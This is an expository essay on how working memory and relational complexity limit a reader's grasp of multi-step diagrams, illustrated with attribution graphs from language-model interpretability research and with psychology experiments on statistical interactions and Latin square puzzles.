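# Relational Complexity and Working Memory in Reading Multi-Step Diagrams

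## What a reader does with a multi-step diagram

A multi-step diagram shows a process as parts joined by arrows, and a reader must combine several arrows to understand how the beginning produces the end. Examples include food webs, wiring plans, and the diagrams researchers now make of the inside of artificial neural networks. Two ideas from psychology help explain how much of such a diagram a reader can understand. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep active and use while thinking. Relational complexity is the number of interacting variables a person must consider together in the hardest step of a task. Psychologists often put the limit on each at about four, so the two are easy to confuse.

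### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The researchers wanted to know whether the model did the same or had memorised the answer. They drew a diagram of what they found, which in its simplest form has three boxes in a row, "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin", with an arrow from each box to the next.

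A node-link diagram shows things as points or boxes, called nodes, and their connections as lines or arrows, called links. Each link on a path from one node to another is a hop, so the path from "Dallas" to "Austin", which has two links, is two hops long.

While a language model works on a sentence, many small units inside it become more or less active. Researchers have methods for finding patterns in that activity that they can describe, and each such pattern is called a feature. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another might push the model towards naming a capital city. An attribution graph is a node-link diagram whose boxes stand for the features that led a model to one particular output, with an estimated strength of influence for each arrow.

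Often several features do nearly the same job. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, describes three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, in a case where only the word's first letter matters. The paper draws such a group as a single node, called a supernode. The "Texas" box is a supernode, and the arrow into it means, roughly, that activity in the Dallas group raised activity in the Texas group. The drawing leaves out a good deal, including a shortcut the model used alongside the two-step route, but it is enough to show what a reader has to do.

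To read even a single link, the reader has to find where the arrow starts, where it ends, and its sign. The sign matters because some arrows in attribution graphs show one group of features suppressing another. Ameisen and colleagues made a graph for a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, in which basketball features raise the answer "basketball" and lower the answer "football". A reader who misses the sign could think that the basketball features raise "football" too.

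After reading two links correctly, the reader must still combine them to have an explanation. The Dallas features raise the Texas features, and the Texas features raise the answer "Austin", so the model got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. This conclusion is more useful than the separate links because it supports predictions about cases nobody has diagrammed yet. For example, the reader would expect a sentence about Oakland to lead through "California" to "Sacramento".

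The reader has to remember some conclusions while working through the diagram. Besides the row of three boxes, the published drawing has a second branch that starts at the word "capital", runs to a group labeled "say a capital", and joins the main path just before the answer. Someone who reads this branch first concludes that something here pushes the model towards naming a capital, though not a particular one, and must remember this while working through Dallas and Texas. An intermediate result is a conclusion about one part of a chain that the reader needs for a later part. It differs from the "Texas" box in the middle, which depicts a step in the model's computation, and it may sum up one box or a dozen.

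Readers sometimes lose track of an earlier step and need to look back at it. Looking again at a part of the diagram already viewed is called a revisit. Ameisen and colleagues evidently expected many revisits. Their graphs often contain hundreds of nodes even after they discard the weaker nodes and arrows, and they designed their viewing program so that a researcher can trace a path and then return to nodes and paths explored earlier.

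### Working memory and chunks

*What Limits Working Memory Capacity?* (Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues, 2016) defines working memory as the system that "holds mental representations available for processing". Psychologists measure its capacity in chunks, which are units of any size that a person remembers as one item.

Miller (1956) made the idea famous in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Miller observed that people can repeat back a list of about seven items straight after hearing it, and that this number changes little when each item carries more information. A random English word carries far more information than a binary digit, yet people can repeat back more than half as many words as digits. If memory held a fixed amount of information, people could repeat back far fewer words than they do. The number of chunks stays roughly constant, so a person who can pack more into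 each chunk can remember more.

Miller's example of packing is a string of eighteen binary digits, 101000100111001110. Hardly anyone can repeat it after one hearing. But a person who knows the code that gives each group of three digits a single-digit name (000 is 0, 001 is 1, and so on up to 111, which is 7) can turn the string into 504716, which is a manageable six items. This works only if the person knows the code well. Someone learning Morse code hears every dot and dash separately at first, then learns to hear letters, then words and eventually whole phrases. Similarly, a reader new to attribution graphs presumably has to decode the label "say a capital" each time it appears, but with practice comes to read it as one item.

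Miller suspected that the many sevens in psychology were a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the real limit is lower, about four chunks on average and between three and five for most purposes. Cowan's estimate is lower because it tries to exclude the effects of rehearsal and grouping. In an ordinary memory test, people silently repeat the items and join them into larger groups, so nobody can tell how many chunks they were holding. Someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in "fbicbsibmirs" can recall all twelve letters, and counting letters would put their capacity at twelve when they held only four chunks. Cowan therefore defined a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with whatever else the person is holding in mind, and relied on tasks that give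 people little chance to build new groups.

This number can't be applied directly to diagrams as a limit of about four hops, because Cowan estimated it for different conditions. To get a clean estimate, Cowan excluded tasks in which the display stays visible while people answer, because they can then empty their memory and refill it from the display. Cowan also excluded tasks in which people must store the intermediate results of their own processing, because those results take up room in memory. Someone reading a diagram is normally in both situations at once. Being able to look back at the diagram makes the task easier than the estimate would suggest, while having to store intermediate results makes it harder.

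The figure of four is itself disputed. The psychologist Pascual-Leone, who puts adult capacity closer to seven, objected that Cowan had counted the facts a person holds but not the operation the person is carrying out on them, which also needs attention. Cowan replied that the tasks behind the higher figure show people the material for long enough to let them regroup or rehearse it. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, concluded that the two views can be at least partly reconciled, with the operation taking one unit of capacity in the kind of task that supports the lower figure. If they are right, a reader who has to keep a rule in mind while following arrows (for example, that two negative links in a row make a positive effect) may have less room left for the links themselves.

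Memory matters even when the whole diagram is in view, partly because a conclusion such as "this branch pushes towards some capital" exists only in the reader's head unless the reader writes it down. A second reason is less certain. Oberauer and colleagues think there are reasons to believe that the capacity limit also applies to information in a person's surroundings, when the person has to make several pieces of it available for thinking at the same time. If so, a reader can see a dozen boxes and still use only a few of them to reach one conclusion.

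Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, proposed that the limit applies more to the temporary links between items than to the items themselves. A reader who reached this limit would remember that the diagram contained Texas, California, Austin and Sacramento, but be unsure which city went with which state. This loss is especially serious in a node-link diagram, because its purpose is to show connections.

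### Holding an item and using it

The discussion so far has treated working memory as storage. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998), which introduced the full theory of relational complexity, distinguishes information that a person stores for later from information that the person is using now to make a decision. Its example is adding 79 and 86 in the head.

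Most people begin with the units. They add 9 and 6 to get 15, and during that step they must not only remember the two numbers but use them together, because the answer depends on both. Next they add 7, 8 and the carried 1 to get 16. The 5 from the 15 has no bearing on this step, but they have to store it until the end, when 16 tens and 5 units make 165. So while adding the tens, a person is storing the 5 and using the 7, the 8 and the 1. Forgetting the 5 is a storage problem, and writing it down solves it. A person who cannot work out what 7, 8 and 1 come to has a different problem, which having all three numbers on paper may not solve.

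The Dallas diagram has the same structure. While working out that Dallas leads to Texas, the reader holds in memory the conclusion from the other branch, that the model is going to name some capital. Where the branches join, the reader needs both conclusions to arrive at Austin, because either one alone would leave many other answers possible.

Researchers disagree about whether storing items and using them draw on one limit or two. Cowan treats them as sharing a single focus of attention. In a commentary printed with Cowan's article, Halford, Phillips and Wilson answered that holding the numbers 7 and 4 in mind is plainly different from adding them to get 11, and that two separate limits could both be four by coincidence. They grant that a person has to hold an item in mind to process it. Either way, the difference matters in practice for someone reading a diagram, because looking back can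 restore a forgotten item, but it is much less clear that it helps when a step requires the reader to process too much at once.

### How many steps?

The difficulty of a multi-step diagram depends on at least three quantities, and a diagram can be high on one and low on the others. So there is no single number, such as four, for how many steps a person can combine into one explanation.

A chain with many hops need not demand much of the reader at any one moment. Halford and colleagues mention counting the peas in a box, which can take hundreds of steps, each trivial. The equivalent in a diagram would be twenty boxes in a line, where each arrow shows whether one box raises or lowers the next, and the reader wants to know whether the first box ends up raising the last. The reader only has to remember one word, "raises" or "lowers", and the rule that it flips at every "lowers" arrow. This takes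 a while, and each arrow is another chance to make a mistake, but the last step is no more complicated than the second.

A step is also harder when more variables interact in it. A variable here is a slot that different values can fill. For example, the city could be Dallas or Oakland, and the state would change with it. The step from "Dallas" to "Texas" relates two variables, a city and a state. Where the branches join, the reader has to relate three: a state, the thing the sentence asks for, and an answer. If the sentence had asked for the capital in a particular year, the year would have been a fourth variable, making the step harder without making the chain longer. Halford and colleagues' limit of about four applies to the number of variables that interact in a single step, and they rate a whole task by its most complex step. The number of arrows arriving at a box is an unreliable guide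 to how many variables interact there. If five causes simply add up, the reader can take them one at a time and keep a running total. Causes interact only if the effect of one depends on the state of another.

The number of intermediate results a reader has to hold at once depends mostly on the shape of the diagram. Suppose five branches of two arrows each meet at a final box. Even if each arrow is easy to follow, the reader has four results to hold while working through the fifth branch. If the same ten arrows formed a single chain, the reader would have only one result to hold at a time. A reader who can see the diagram can also hold fewer results by looking back at it more often.

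Memory load and relational complexity are separable, but one can turn into the other at a junction where five branches meet. If any one branch is enough to produce the outcome, the reader can check the branches one at a time and forget each before moving on. If the outcome depends on how all five combine, the reader has to recall their conclusions and consider them together, so a memory problem becomes a step with at least five interacting variables.

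## How relational complexity is counted

Counting the variables that interact at a junction is harder than it looks. Several arrows can count as one variable, and a box with only three incoming arrows can involve four. Halford and colleagues start with the exact mathematical definition of a relation and add much less exact assumptions about how people carry out tasks. Most of the disagreement covered below concerns these assumptions.

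### Relations and tasks

A relation is a set of ordered combinations of values that go together. "Bigger than" contains the pairs (horse, mouse) and (whale, dolphin) but not (mouse, horse). In general, an n-ary relation on the sets S1, S2, …, Sn is a subset of S1 × S2 × … × Sn, which is the collection of all ordered combinations with one member from each set. The subset contains the combinations for which the relation holds, and n is the relation's arity.

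Halford and colleagues give the example of choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money a person has, a list of pairs, each matching an amount of money with a restaurant, describes it completely and forms a binary relation. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when the person has plenty of money, the description needs triples of money, importance and restaurant, which form a ternary relation. If the person is also tempted to overspend when hungry, except when very poor, the relation becomes quaternary.

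The outcome counts as a variable, so three causes that interact to produce one effect form a quaternary relation. A box with three interacting inputs therefore reaches the proposed limit of four variables.

Anything that stays the same doesn't add to the count. Halford, Wilson and Phillips illustrate this in their reply to critics, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes* (1998), with two sets of equations to solve for x. Every equation has five symbols, but the sets differ in complexity. In the set x + 1 = 7, x + 1 = 8, x + 1 = 5 and x + 1 = 6, only x and the total vary, so the complexity is two. In the set x + 4 = 7, x + 3 = 7, x + 4 = 8 and x + 3 = 8, the number added also varies, so the complexity is three.

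A task is as complex as its hardest step, and Halford and colleagues add that complexity is counted for the least demanding strategy people have for that task. The count therefore depends on how the task is done, so tasks that use the same facts can have different counts. Halford and colleagues describe an experiment in which Andrews and Halford told young children that red goes above green and green above blue. Some children built the tower, which they could do one relation at a time by putting green on blue and then red on green. Others had to predict whether red or blue would end up higher, which required combining both relations in their heads. Building was easier, but there was no significant difference between building and predicting once the experimenters controlled how many relations a child had to consider in a single decision.

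### One relation among four variables

The proposed limit is that people can process about one relation linking four variables at once, not four relations. Halford, Wilson and Phillips restate this limit in *Relational knowledge* (2010) as "one quaternary relation in parallel".

A quaternary relation among A, B, C and D connects all six pairs of variables, while two separate binary relations, one between A and B and one between C and D, connect only two pairs. If each variable has ten possible values, the two binary relations have 200 possible pairs in total, and the quaternary relation has 10,000 possible combinations. Halford and colleagues doubt that people can process even two independent relations at once, because coordinating them would make them parts of a single larger relation. They do accept that a person can hold several relations between the same things together. For example,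 a mare can be the mother of a foal, love it and feed it, but there are still only two variables.

Four arrows in a row connect five boxes, and whether a reader ever has to consider more than two or three of the boxes together depends on the question. The theory therefore doesn't support the idea that a reader can take in four arrows at a glance.

### Why another variable might cost so much

Halford and colleagues propose a reason for the limit, using a small neural network as a model of how a brain might hold a relation. They represent each item by a vector, a list of n numbers that stand for the activity of n units. To store "John loves Mary", the network needs one vector each for "loves", John and Mary. It also needs n × n × n binding units, one for every way of picking one number from each vector. The activity of each binding unit is the product of its three numbers. In general, a relation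 with k arguments (the places that its variables fill) needs n^(k+1) binding units, where the extra 1 in the exponent is for the name of the relation.

With vectors of 16 numbers, a binary relation needs 4,096 binding units, a ternary one 65,536 and a quaternary one 1,048,576. A relation with five variables would need nearly 17 million, while two separate binary relations would need only 8,192 in total. The network can add many facts about the same relation to the same binding units, so the number of units needed grows with the number of variables and hardly at all with the number of facts.

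This explains why each further variable might require far more resources than the one before, but it doesn't show that the limit should be four, since n could be anything. The growth is also less severe than the formula suggests. In one simulation, a quaternary network with vectors of 16 numbers could still distinguish stored facts from others after the authors removed 93.75% of its binding units, leaving it with as many as an intact ternary network. The authors conclude that the limit is soft and that performance gradually worsens as variables are added.

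The resources required also depend on the design of the network. Plate, a computer scientist commenting on the article, defended a design that compresses each combination into a vector of fixed length, so that storage grows with the number of facts a person knows instead of the number of possible facts. Halford and colleagues answer that such a network produces ambiguous output unless it has an additional memory to clean up the results, and that this memory can require more resources than the compression saves. A third design links items by making their units fire at the same moments. It has room for about five distinct timings, enough for the name of a relation and four arguments. Two quite different designs thus point to a low limit, but the case for a limit of four has to come from experiments on people.

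### Splitting a relation and rejoining it

The effective complexity of a relation is the lowest arity to which it can be reduced without losing information, so a list of triples may not need three interacting variables. To test whether a relation can be reduced, Halford and colleagues split it into smaller relations, rejoin them and check for combinations that weren't in the original.

One example starts with three facts: John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. As written, they form a ternary relation among person, game and place. This relation can be split into two lists, one of who played what (John tennis, John soccer, Mark soccer) and one of where each game took place (tennis at the school, soccer at the park). Matching the lists by game recovers exactly the original three facts, because the place depends only on the game,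 whoever was playing. The effective complexity is therefore only two.

Adding a fourth fact, that Mark played soccer at the school, doesn't change the list of who played what, but the list of places now has soccer at both the park and the school. Rejoining the lists produces all four true facts and also "John played soccer at the school", which is false. Splitting the facts by person or by place produces false combinations too. Even someone who keeps all three possible lists of pairs can't rule out the false statement, because John did play soccer, John did play at the school, and somebody did play soccer at the school. Only the full triples show that John never played soccer at the school, so the fourth fact makes the relation ternary.

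Any relation can be reduced to binary ones by giving each event its own label. For example, if JTS stands for "John played tennis at the school", the event can be listed as the pairs (JTS, John), (JTS, tennis) and (JTS, school). The authors answer that a person has to process the whole triple to create the label, so the label reduces complexity only afterwards. This is a reasonable answer for someone meeting new material, and it also suggests why familiar material is easier, since the labels already exist.

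### Why combining two links involves three variables

If John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Sue, then John is taller than Sue. Psychologists call this a transitive inference. Halford and colleagues classify it as ternary, although each of the three statements is a binary relation. This matters for diagrams because joining two arrows into one conclusion has the same form.

Their formal argument applies the splitting test to the inference itself. They take four items in order, a, b, c and d, and list the valid inferences in three columns: one premise, the other premise and the conclusion. Splitting the list at the second premise and rejoining it produces some invalid inferences, such as "a is above c and c is above d, so b is above d." Splitting it at either of the other columns also produces invalid inferences.

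This argument considers only splits into two lists, which weakens it. Keeping all three lists of pairs, including the one that matches the first premise with the conclusion, removes the invalid inferences and leaves exactly the original four. The sports example still cannot be rebuilt from all three lists, so the argument holds for it but not for the transitive inference. In an appendix, Halford and colleagues themselves rebuild the ordering "a is larger than b, which is larger than c" from three binary relations.

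A better reason to count three, given in the authors' reply, is psychological. Suppose someone hears that John is smarter than Stan and that Tom is smarter than John. The first statement leaves John in first or second place, and the second leaves him in second or third. Together, the statements put John second. Working out the order mentally therefore requires considering three people and two statements at once. Maybery, Bain and Halford tested this in 1986 by asking adults to say "beep" whenever they heard a tone while reading such statements. As the theory predicts, responses slowed while people were combining the second statement with the first. This pattern did not appear when the two statements had nobody in common.

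Ordering more items doesn't raise the count. Chalmers and McGonigle objected that arranging eight items would require a relation among eight variables, far more than any adult could handle, yet seven-year-olds can do the task. Halford and colleagues reply that this confuses the whole task with its hardest step. Someone who knows that A comes before C, and then learns that A comes before B, has two possible orders, ABC and ACB. Learning that B comes before C leaves only ABC. The person can fit in the remaining items the same way, and no single decision involves more than three items.

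The count can also fall to two, depending on the order of the information. Waltz, Knowlton and Holyoak describe an experiment in which people arranged cards by height after reading statements such as "Bob taller than Fred". When the statements came in order of height, people could add each new name to the end of the row, considering one relation at a time. When the order was scrambled, they had to combine two relations. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, were more than 80% correct on the ordered version, even with five names, but no better than chance on the scrambled one. Patients with damage elsewhere and healthy people stayed above 80% on both. The two versions had the same number of names and statements, so neither number can explain the difference.

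### Two small diagrams

The following are worked applications of the test to node-link diagrams, which Halford and colleagues did not discuss in these terms.

The simpler diagram is a chain, A→B→C→D. If each box is either active (1) or inactive (0), and each box after A is active exactly when the one before it is, only two combinations are possible, (1,1,1,1) and (0,0,0,0). These can be split into the links A–B, B–C and C–D. Rejoining the links by matching the values of B and C gives back the same two combinations, so the chain splits into binary relations without loss. The same is true of longer chains. If one of the arrows suppresses the next box instead of activating it, the combinations change but the chain still splits without loss.

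A reader who only wants to know what happens to D when A is active can follow the chain one link at a time. To reach the more general conclusion that A controls D, the reader has to join links. The reader first joins A–B and B–C to conclude that A controls C, which involves three variables. The reader can then set B aside and join A–C to C–D, which again involves three. A chain of twenty links would take nineteen of these ternary steps.

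The other diagram also has four boxes, but A, B and C all point to D, and D is active only when all three are. Each of the eight input combinations fixes the value of D, so there are eight valid rows. D is 1 in the row (1,1,1,1) and 0 in the other seven. A ternary description lists the combinations of values that occur for each set of three variables, and it is sufficient if only the valid rows match all four lists. The eight valid rows match, but so does (1,1,1,0), in which all three inputs are active and D is not. The table shows how this false row matches all four lists.

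| Variables | Their values in the false row | A valid row with the same values |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 1, 1 | (1,1,1,1) |
| A, B, D | 1, 1, 0 | (1,1,0,0) |
| A, C, D | 1, 1, 0 | (1,0,1,0) |
| B, C, D | 1, 1, 0 | (0,1,1,0) |

Nobody can detect the error by looking at three variables at a time, so the relation is quaternary. The chain and the junction have the same number of boxes and the same number of arrows.

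A reader can still make the junction easier by adding a variable that isn't in the drawing, such as E, which means "A and B are both active". Working out E involves A, B and E, and working out D then involves E, C and D. Joining these two relations and removing E gives exactly the eight valid rows. The reader has replaced one quaternary step with two ternary ones, but must think of E and remember its value. Unlike the label JTS, E doesn't require the reader to process the whole relation beforehand, because it ignores C.

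A reader can't always sum up an intermediate result as a yes or no. Suppose A determines whether D copies B or C. A reader who considers A and B first has three possibilities to remember: D will be active, D will be inactive, or D will do whatever C does. Each step still involves three variables, but the intermediate result is harder to hold in mind, and relational complexity doesn't capture this difference.

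### Segmentation, chunking and overload

Introducing E is an example of segmentation, which means breaking a task into smaller steps done one after another. Adding 79 and 86 column by column is another. Halford and colleagues assume that people segment whenever they can and never process more at once than they need to.

Sometimes the material prevents segmentation. Their example is the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept," which means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. English speakers have no good strategy for taking such a sentence in parts, so they have to work out who did what to whom more or less all at once. The same facts are easy to understand in separate statements. Segmentation also requires someone to have found a suitable series of steps. Schools teach the steps for adding long numbers, but most readers haven't been taught the steps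 for a new diagram, and to find them they have to understand something of how the whole diagram fits together.

Conceptual chunking also reduces the load, by treating several related variables as one. Velocity is distance divided by time, so it is a relation among three variables. But a driver can read it off a dial as a single value, such as 60 kilometres per hour, without thinking about distance or time. Acceleration is the change from one velocity to another divided by the time it takes, which makes four variables if each velocity is a chunk, or six if both are unpacked into distances and times. Acceleration can itself become a chunk, so that force is mass times acceleration. This is how people come to understand concepts that involve many more than four variables.

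The chunk hides the relation inside it. The dial reads "60" whether a car covered 60 kilometres in one hour or 120 in two. To work out what happens to the velocity when the distance doubles and the time is halved, a person has to go back to all three variables. A supernode carries a similar risk, since it hides how the features inside it relate to one another.

Chunking can be temporary. To put A, B and C in order, a person can treat B and C as a pair, compare A with that pair, then separate the pair and compare B with C. This works as long as no single decision depends on the relations among all three.

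When a task is too complex and neither method is available, people fall back on a simpler version of it. Halford and colleagues compare this to a researcher who runs an experiment with three interacting factors but analyses them only two at a time, and so finds most of the effects but misses the one that depends on all three. Similarly, a reader of the junction diagram might lose track of C and conclude that D is active whenever A and B are. This simpler rule is wrong for only one of the eight combinations of inputs, when A and B are active and C isn't, so the reader could answer correctly many times without discovering the mistake.

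### Can the count be made to fit any result?

A defender of the theory could seemingly explain any result by saying that people who fail a task had to process too many variables and that people who succeed chunked or segmented it. Pascual-Leone made this objection in a commentary printed with the 1998 article, calling chunking and segmentation "theoretical loopholes for explaining away empirical anomalies". One of the disputed cases was proportion, as in 4/8 = 12/24, which can count as three, four or six variables. Halford and colleagues count four, one for each number. Pascual-Leone counted six, adding one for the idea of proportion and one for the operation of taking a ratio. Halford and colleagues replied that a person can also turn each side into 0.5 and compare the results, which takes only ternary steps, although planning that method or understanding why it works still takes all four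 variables.

Sweller, who was more sympathetic to the theory, used a puzzle to raise this problem, one that the authors had borrowed from Sweller's own work. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find this surprisingly hard. Sweller pointed out that a puzzle about numbers can have the same structure and be much easier. Puzzles with the same structure should have the same relational complexity, so something else must explain the difference. Sweller's explanation was that people have practised arithmetic far more than calculations with days. Sweller also cited research showing that versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, could differ in difficulty by a factor of 16 depending on the story used to present them.

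Halford and colleagues reply that the same structure doesn't guarantee the same mental process. If Sunday is day 1 and Friday is day 6, and x is tomorrow, the puzzle becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6. Anyone who knows some algebra can solve this in small steps: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 − 1 = 2, so x + 2 = 6 and x = 4, which is Wednesday. No step has more than three variables, and people know from long practice which steps to take. When the puzzle is stated in days, they have to find the steps themselves, which first requires understanding how all the parts of the puzzle relate. Halford and colleagues attribute the load to planning the steps, which are themselves easy.

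The authors had already said in the original article that people feel the load most when they plan how to solve the puzzle, so the reply is not just an afterthought. It also fits the experience of trying to solve the puzzle. But the authors don't say how many variables the planning involves. Without that number, nobody can check whether planning is more complex in the days version, and Sweller's simpler explanation, that people know arithmetic better, explains the same facts.

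The authors accept that a count needs a model of how people do the task, and that researchers must confirm this model independently before testing predictions from it. They also say they predicted effects of complexity in several tasks before anyone observed them. By 2010, Halford and colleagues were describing a set of assessment rules, the Method for Analysis of Relational Complexity, as their objective criteria. Such rules limit the freedom to adjust a count, though researchers can't use them to tell what a particular reader has learned to treat as one chunk. The strongest evidence comes from experiments like the one with scrambled heights, in which the researchers changed how many relations people had to combine but kept the content the same. A count deserves much less trust if researchers work it out only after seeing which problems people got wrong.

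The argument about planning also applies to diagrams. A reader can easily see where to begin and what to do next in a row of boxes, but when many arrows cross, the reader first has to decide which parts belong together and which to leave for later. This decision could be the hardest step, even if every link and junction is simple.

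## Experiments on the limit of about four variables

To test the limit of four variables, researchers need a task that people can't easily split into smaller steps. They also need a way to add variables without giving people much more to look at. Graphs of statistical interactions nearly meet both needs.

### Interactions in bar graphs

Variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose people rate cakes out of 10. They give chocolate cake 6 when it is fresh and 5 when it is frozen, and they give carrot cake 8 and 4. They prefer fresh cake either way, but by 1 point for chocolate and by 4 points for carrot. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction, because two causes, freshness and flavour, jointly affect the rating. Its size is the difference between the two preferences:

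(8 − 4) − (6 − 5) = 3

Now suppose those ratings are for iced cakes, and that for plain cakes people prefer fresh to frozen by 1 point for chocolate and 2 points for carrot. Changing from chocolate to carrot strengthens the preference by 3 points when the cake is iced, but by only 1 point when it is plain. Because these increases differ, there is a three-way interaction among freshness, flavour and icing. If the 2-point difference between them changed from rich cakes to low-fat ones, the interaction would be four-way.

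When each cause has two values, a graph of a two-way interaction needs 4 bars, and each additional cause doubles the number, to 8, then 16, then 32. The reader can't leave a cause out, because someone who ignored the icing, for example, would average the iced and plain cakes and conclude that carrot strengthens the preference by 2 points, which is wrong for both kinds.

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked 30 academics to complete descriptions of the interactions shown in sets of bar graphs. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction the participants did no better than guessing. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reported that their confidence also fell as the number of interacting variables rose. At the four-way level, participants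 made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The researchers concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process.

A larger interaction normally needs more bars and more words, and either could make it harder to understand. The researchers controlled for this by comparing two small interactions with one larger one. Two two-way interactions take 8 bars, the same as one three-way interaction, and two three-way interactions take 16, the same as one four-way interaction. The amount of text was also nearly equal, so the difference was in how many variables the reader had to combine. The five-way result is harder to interpret because 32 bars are a lot to search through, regardless of the number of variables.

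The researchers chose interactions because these limit how far people can split the task, but some splitting is still possible. Someone with pencil and paper could subtract the bars in pairs, then keep subtracting the results in pairs, finishing a four-way interaction in 15 easy subtractions (8 + 4 + 2 + 1). Someone doing this mentally would have to remember the earlier differences while working out the later ones. The participant who "had to go back" may have been doing something similar and forgotten one. Some errors on four-way interactions could therefore have occurred because people forgot differences, and accuracy scores can't separate these from errors that occurred because people couldn't consider four variables together.

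### Four causes or four variables?

In 1998, Halford, Wilson and Phillips counted the outcome as a variable. By that rule, a two-way interaction is a ternary relation among freshness, flavour and rating. A three-way interaction is quaternary, and a four-way interaction links five variables. In the 2005 study, however, a four-way interaction counts as four variables.

The wording of the descriptions suggests how the two counts fit together. The cake examples above come from *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (Du and Sun, 2022), whose task was based on the 2005 study. The descriptions start with a preference, such as "People prefer fresh cakes to frozen cakes", and then say how other variables change it. A preference combines freshness and rating in one chunk, so a four-way interaction has only four parts, namely the preference, the flavour, the icing and the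 richness.

If readers don't form the chunk, anyone who interprets a four-way interaction correctly is handling five variables, one more than the proposed limit. The accuracy scores don't show whether readers form it. For diagrams it is safer to count causes, because performance got worse when the number of interacting causes rose from three to four, however one counts the outcome.

### Students and the same task

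Du and Sun tested 86 college students who reported knowing little about interactions. The students saw worked examples, practised with feedback, and then answered two problems of each kind by choosing among four options. The graph and the text stayed on the screen until they answered. The table combines the experiment's two groups, which had done different warm-up exercises. The percentages are based on the total number of right answers.

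| Problem | Bars | Students with both right | One right | Neither right | Answers correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 8 | 75 | 8 | 3 | 92% | 24 s |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 65 | 14 | 7 | 84% | 36 s |
| Two three-way interactions | 16 | 63 | 18 | 5 | 84% | 52 s |
| One four-way interaction | 16 | 50 | 23 | 13 | 72% | 65 s |

Du and Sun estimated that the odds of answering correctly were 2.21 times as high for two two-way interactions as for one three-way interaction, and 2.13 times as high for two three-way interactions as for one four-way interaction. Both differences were statistically significant. They correspond to drops of 8 and 12 percentage points in accuracy, which are less dramatic than the odds ratios may sound.

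Students got 84% right whether they interpreted one three-way interaction or two, though two took about 16 seconds longer. When a single four-way interaction used the same total of 16 bars as the two three-way interactions, accuracy fell to 72%. Students always reached the larger graphs later in the session, so practice may have hidden some of the added difficulty. But practice can't explain the gap between the two kinds of 16-bar problem, because students saw those in random order.

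Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, so after brief training these students could usually interpret a four-way interaction. This looks more like a gradual decline than an abrupt drop at four variables. Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions, so their study can't confirm that performance collapses at five variables.

### Latin squares

Birney, Halford and Andrews designed a puzzle, the Latin Square Task, that requires no knowledge of statistics. It shows a four-by-four grid in which some cells contain a circle, square, triangle or cross. Each shape can appear only once in any row or column, as in sudoku, and the person works out which shape belongs in the cell with a question mark.

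In a binary puzzle, the answer follows from a single row or column. For example, if the other cells in the row hold a circle, a square and a triangle, the missing shape is a cross. In a ternary puzzle, the person has to combine one row with one column. The row might hold a circle and a square, which leaves a triangle or a cross, and the column might hold a triangle, which leaves only the cross.

A quaternary puzzle requires several rows or columns together. The following grid is an example:

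| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ? | | | circle |
| Row 2 | | cross | | |
| Row 3 | | | cross | |
| Row 4 | | | | |

The top row must contain a cross. It can't go in column 2 or column 3, which already have one, and a circle fills the last cell, so it must go where the question mark is. The other cells in the question mark's row and column rule out only the circle.

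The counts again depend on chunking. The binary example has three filled cells and one empty one, so it seems to have four variables. It is binary only if the person treats the three known shapes as one set and asks what is missing from it.

Du and Sun gave Latin squares to 215 students. In *Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations*, Robinson, Cocchi and colleagues (2025) gave Latin squares to two groups while recording brain activity, using an MRI scanner for one group and electrodes on the scalp (EEG) for the other.

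| Group | Longest time to view a puzzle | Binary | Ternary | Quaternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Sun, 215 students | 12 s | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| Robinson and colleagues, 40 people (MRI) | 5 s | 97% | 87% | 66% |
| Robinson and colleagues, 45 people (EEG) | 4.5 s | 95% | 81% | 56% |

In all three groups, accuracy fell much further from ternary to quaternary puzzles than from binary to ternary. Guessing would again give 25%. If people either work out the answer or guess, a score of 60% means they worked it out 47% of the time. By the same calculation, the three groups worked out between 42% and 55% of the quaternary puzzles. So with four variables, people fail to work out the answer about half the time. Lack of time is probably not the main reason, because Du and Sun's students had more than twice as long as the others and did no better on quaternary puzzles. However, the studies used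 different sets of puzzles.

Du and Sun also varied the number of steps. Students could solve half of the puzzles directly, but in the other half they first had to work out another cell and remember what it contained. The extra step raised the average time from 5.9 to 8.4 seconds but had no significant effect on accuracy, whereas going from ternary to quaternary puzzles lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. Two steps is a very short chain, but the result shows that adding a step and adding an interacting variable can have quite different effects on the same task.

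Quaternary puzzles may be hard for some other reason. In the example above, asking "what can go in this cell?" doesn't help, and the person has to think of asking "where in this row can the cross go?" They can then rule out the columns one at a time with simple checks. Someone who never thinks of the second question will fail without having tried to consider four variables at once. The same planning problem came up with Sweller's puzzle about days of the week.

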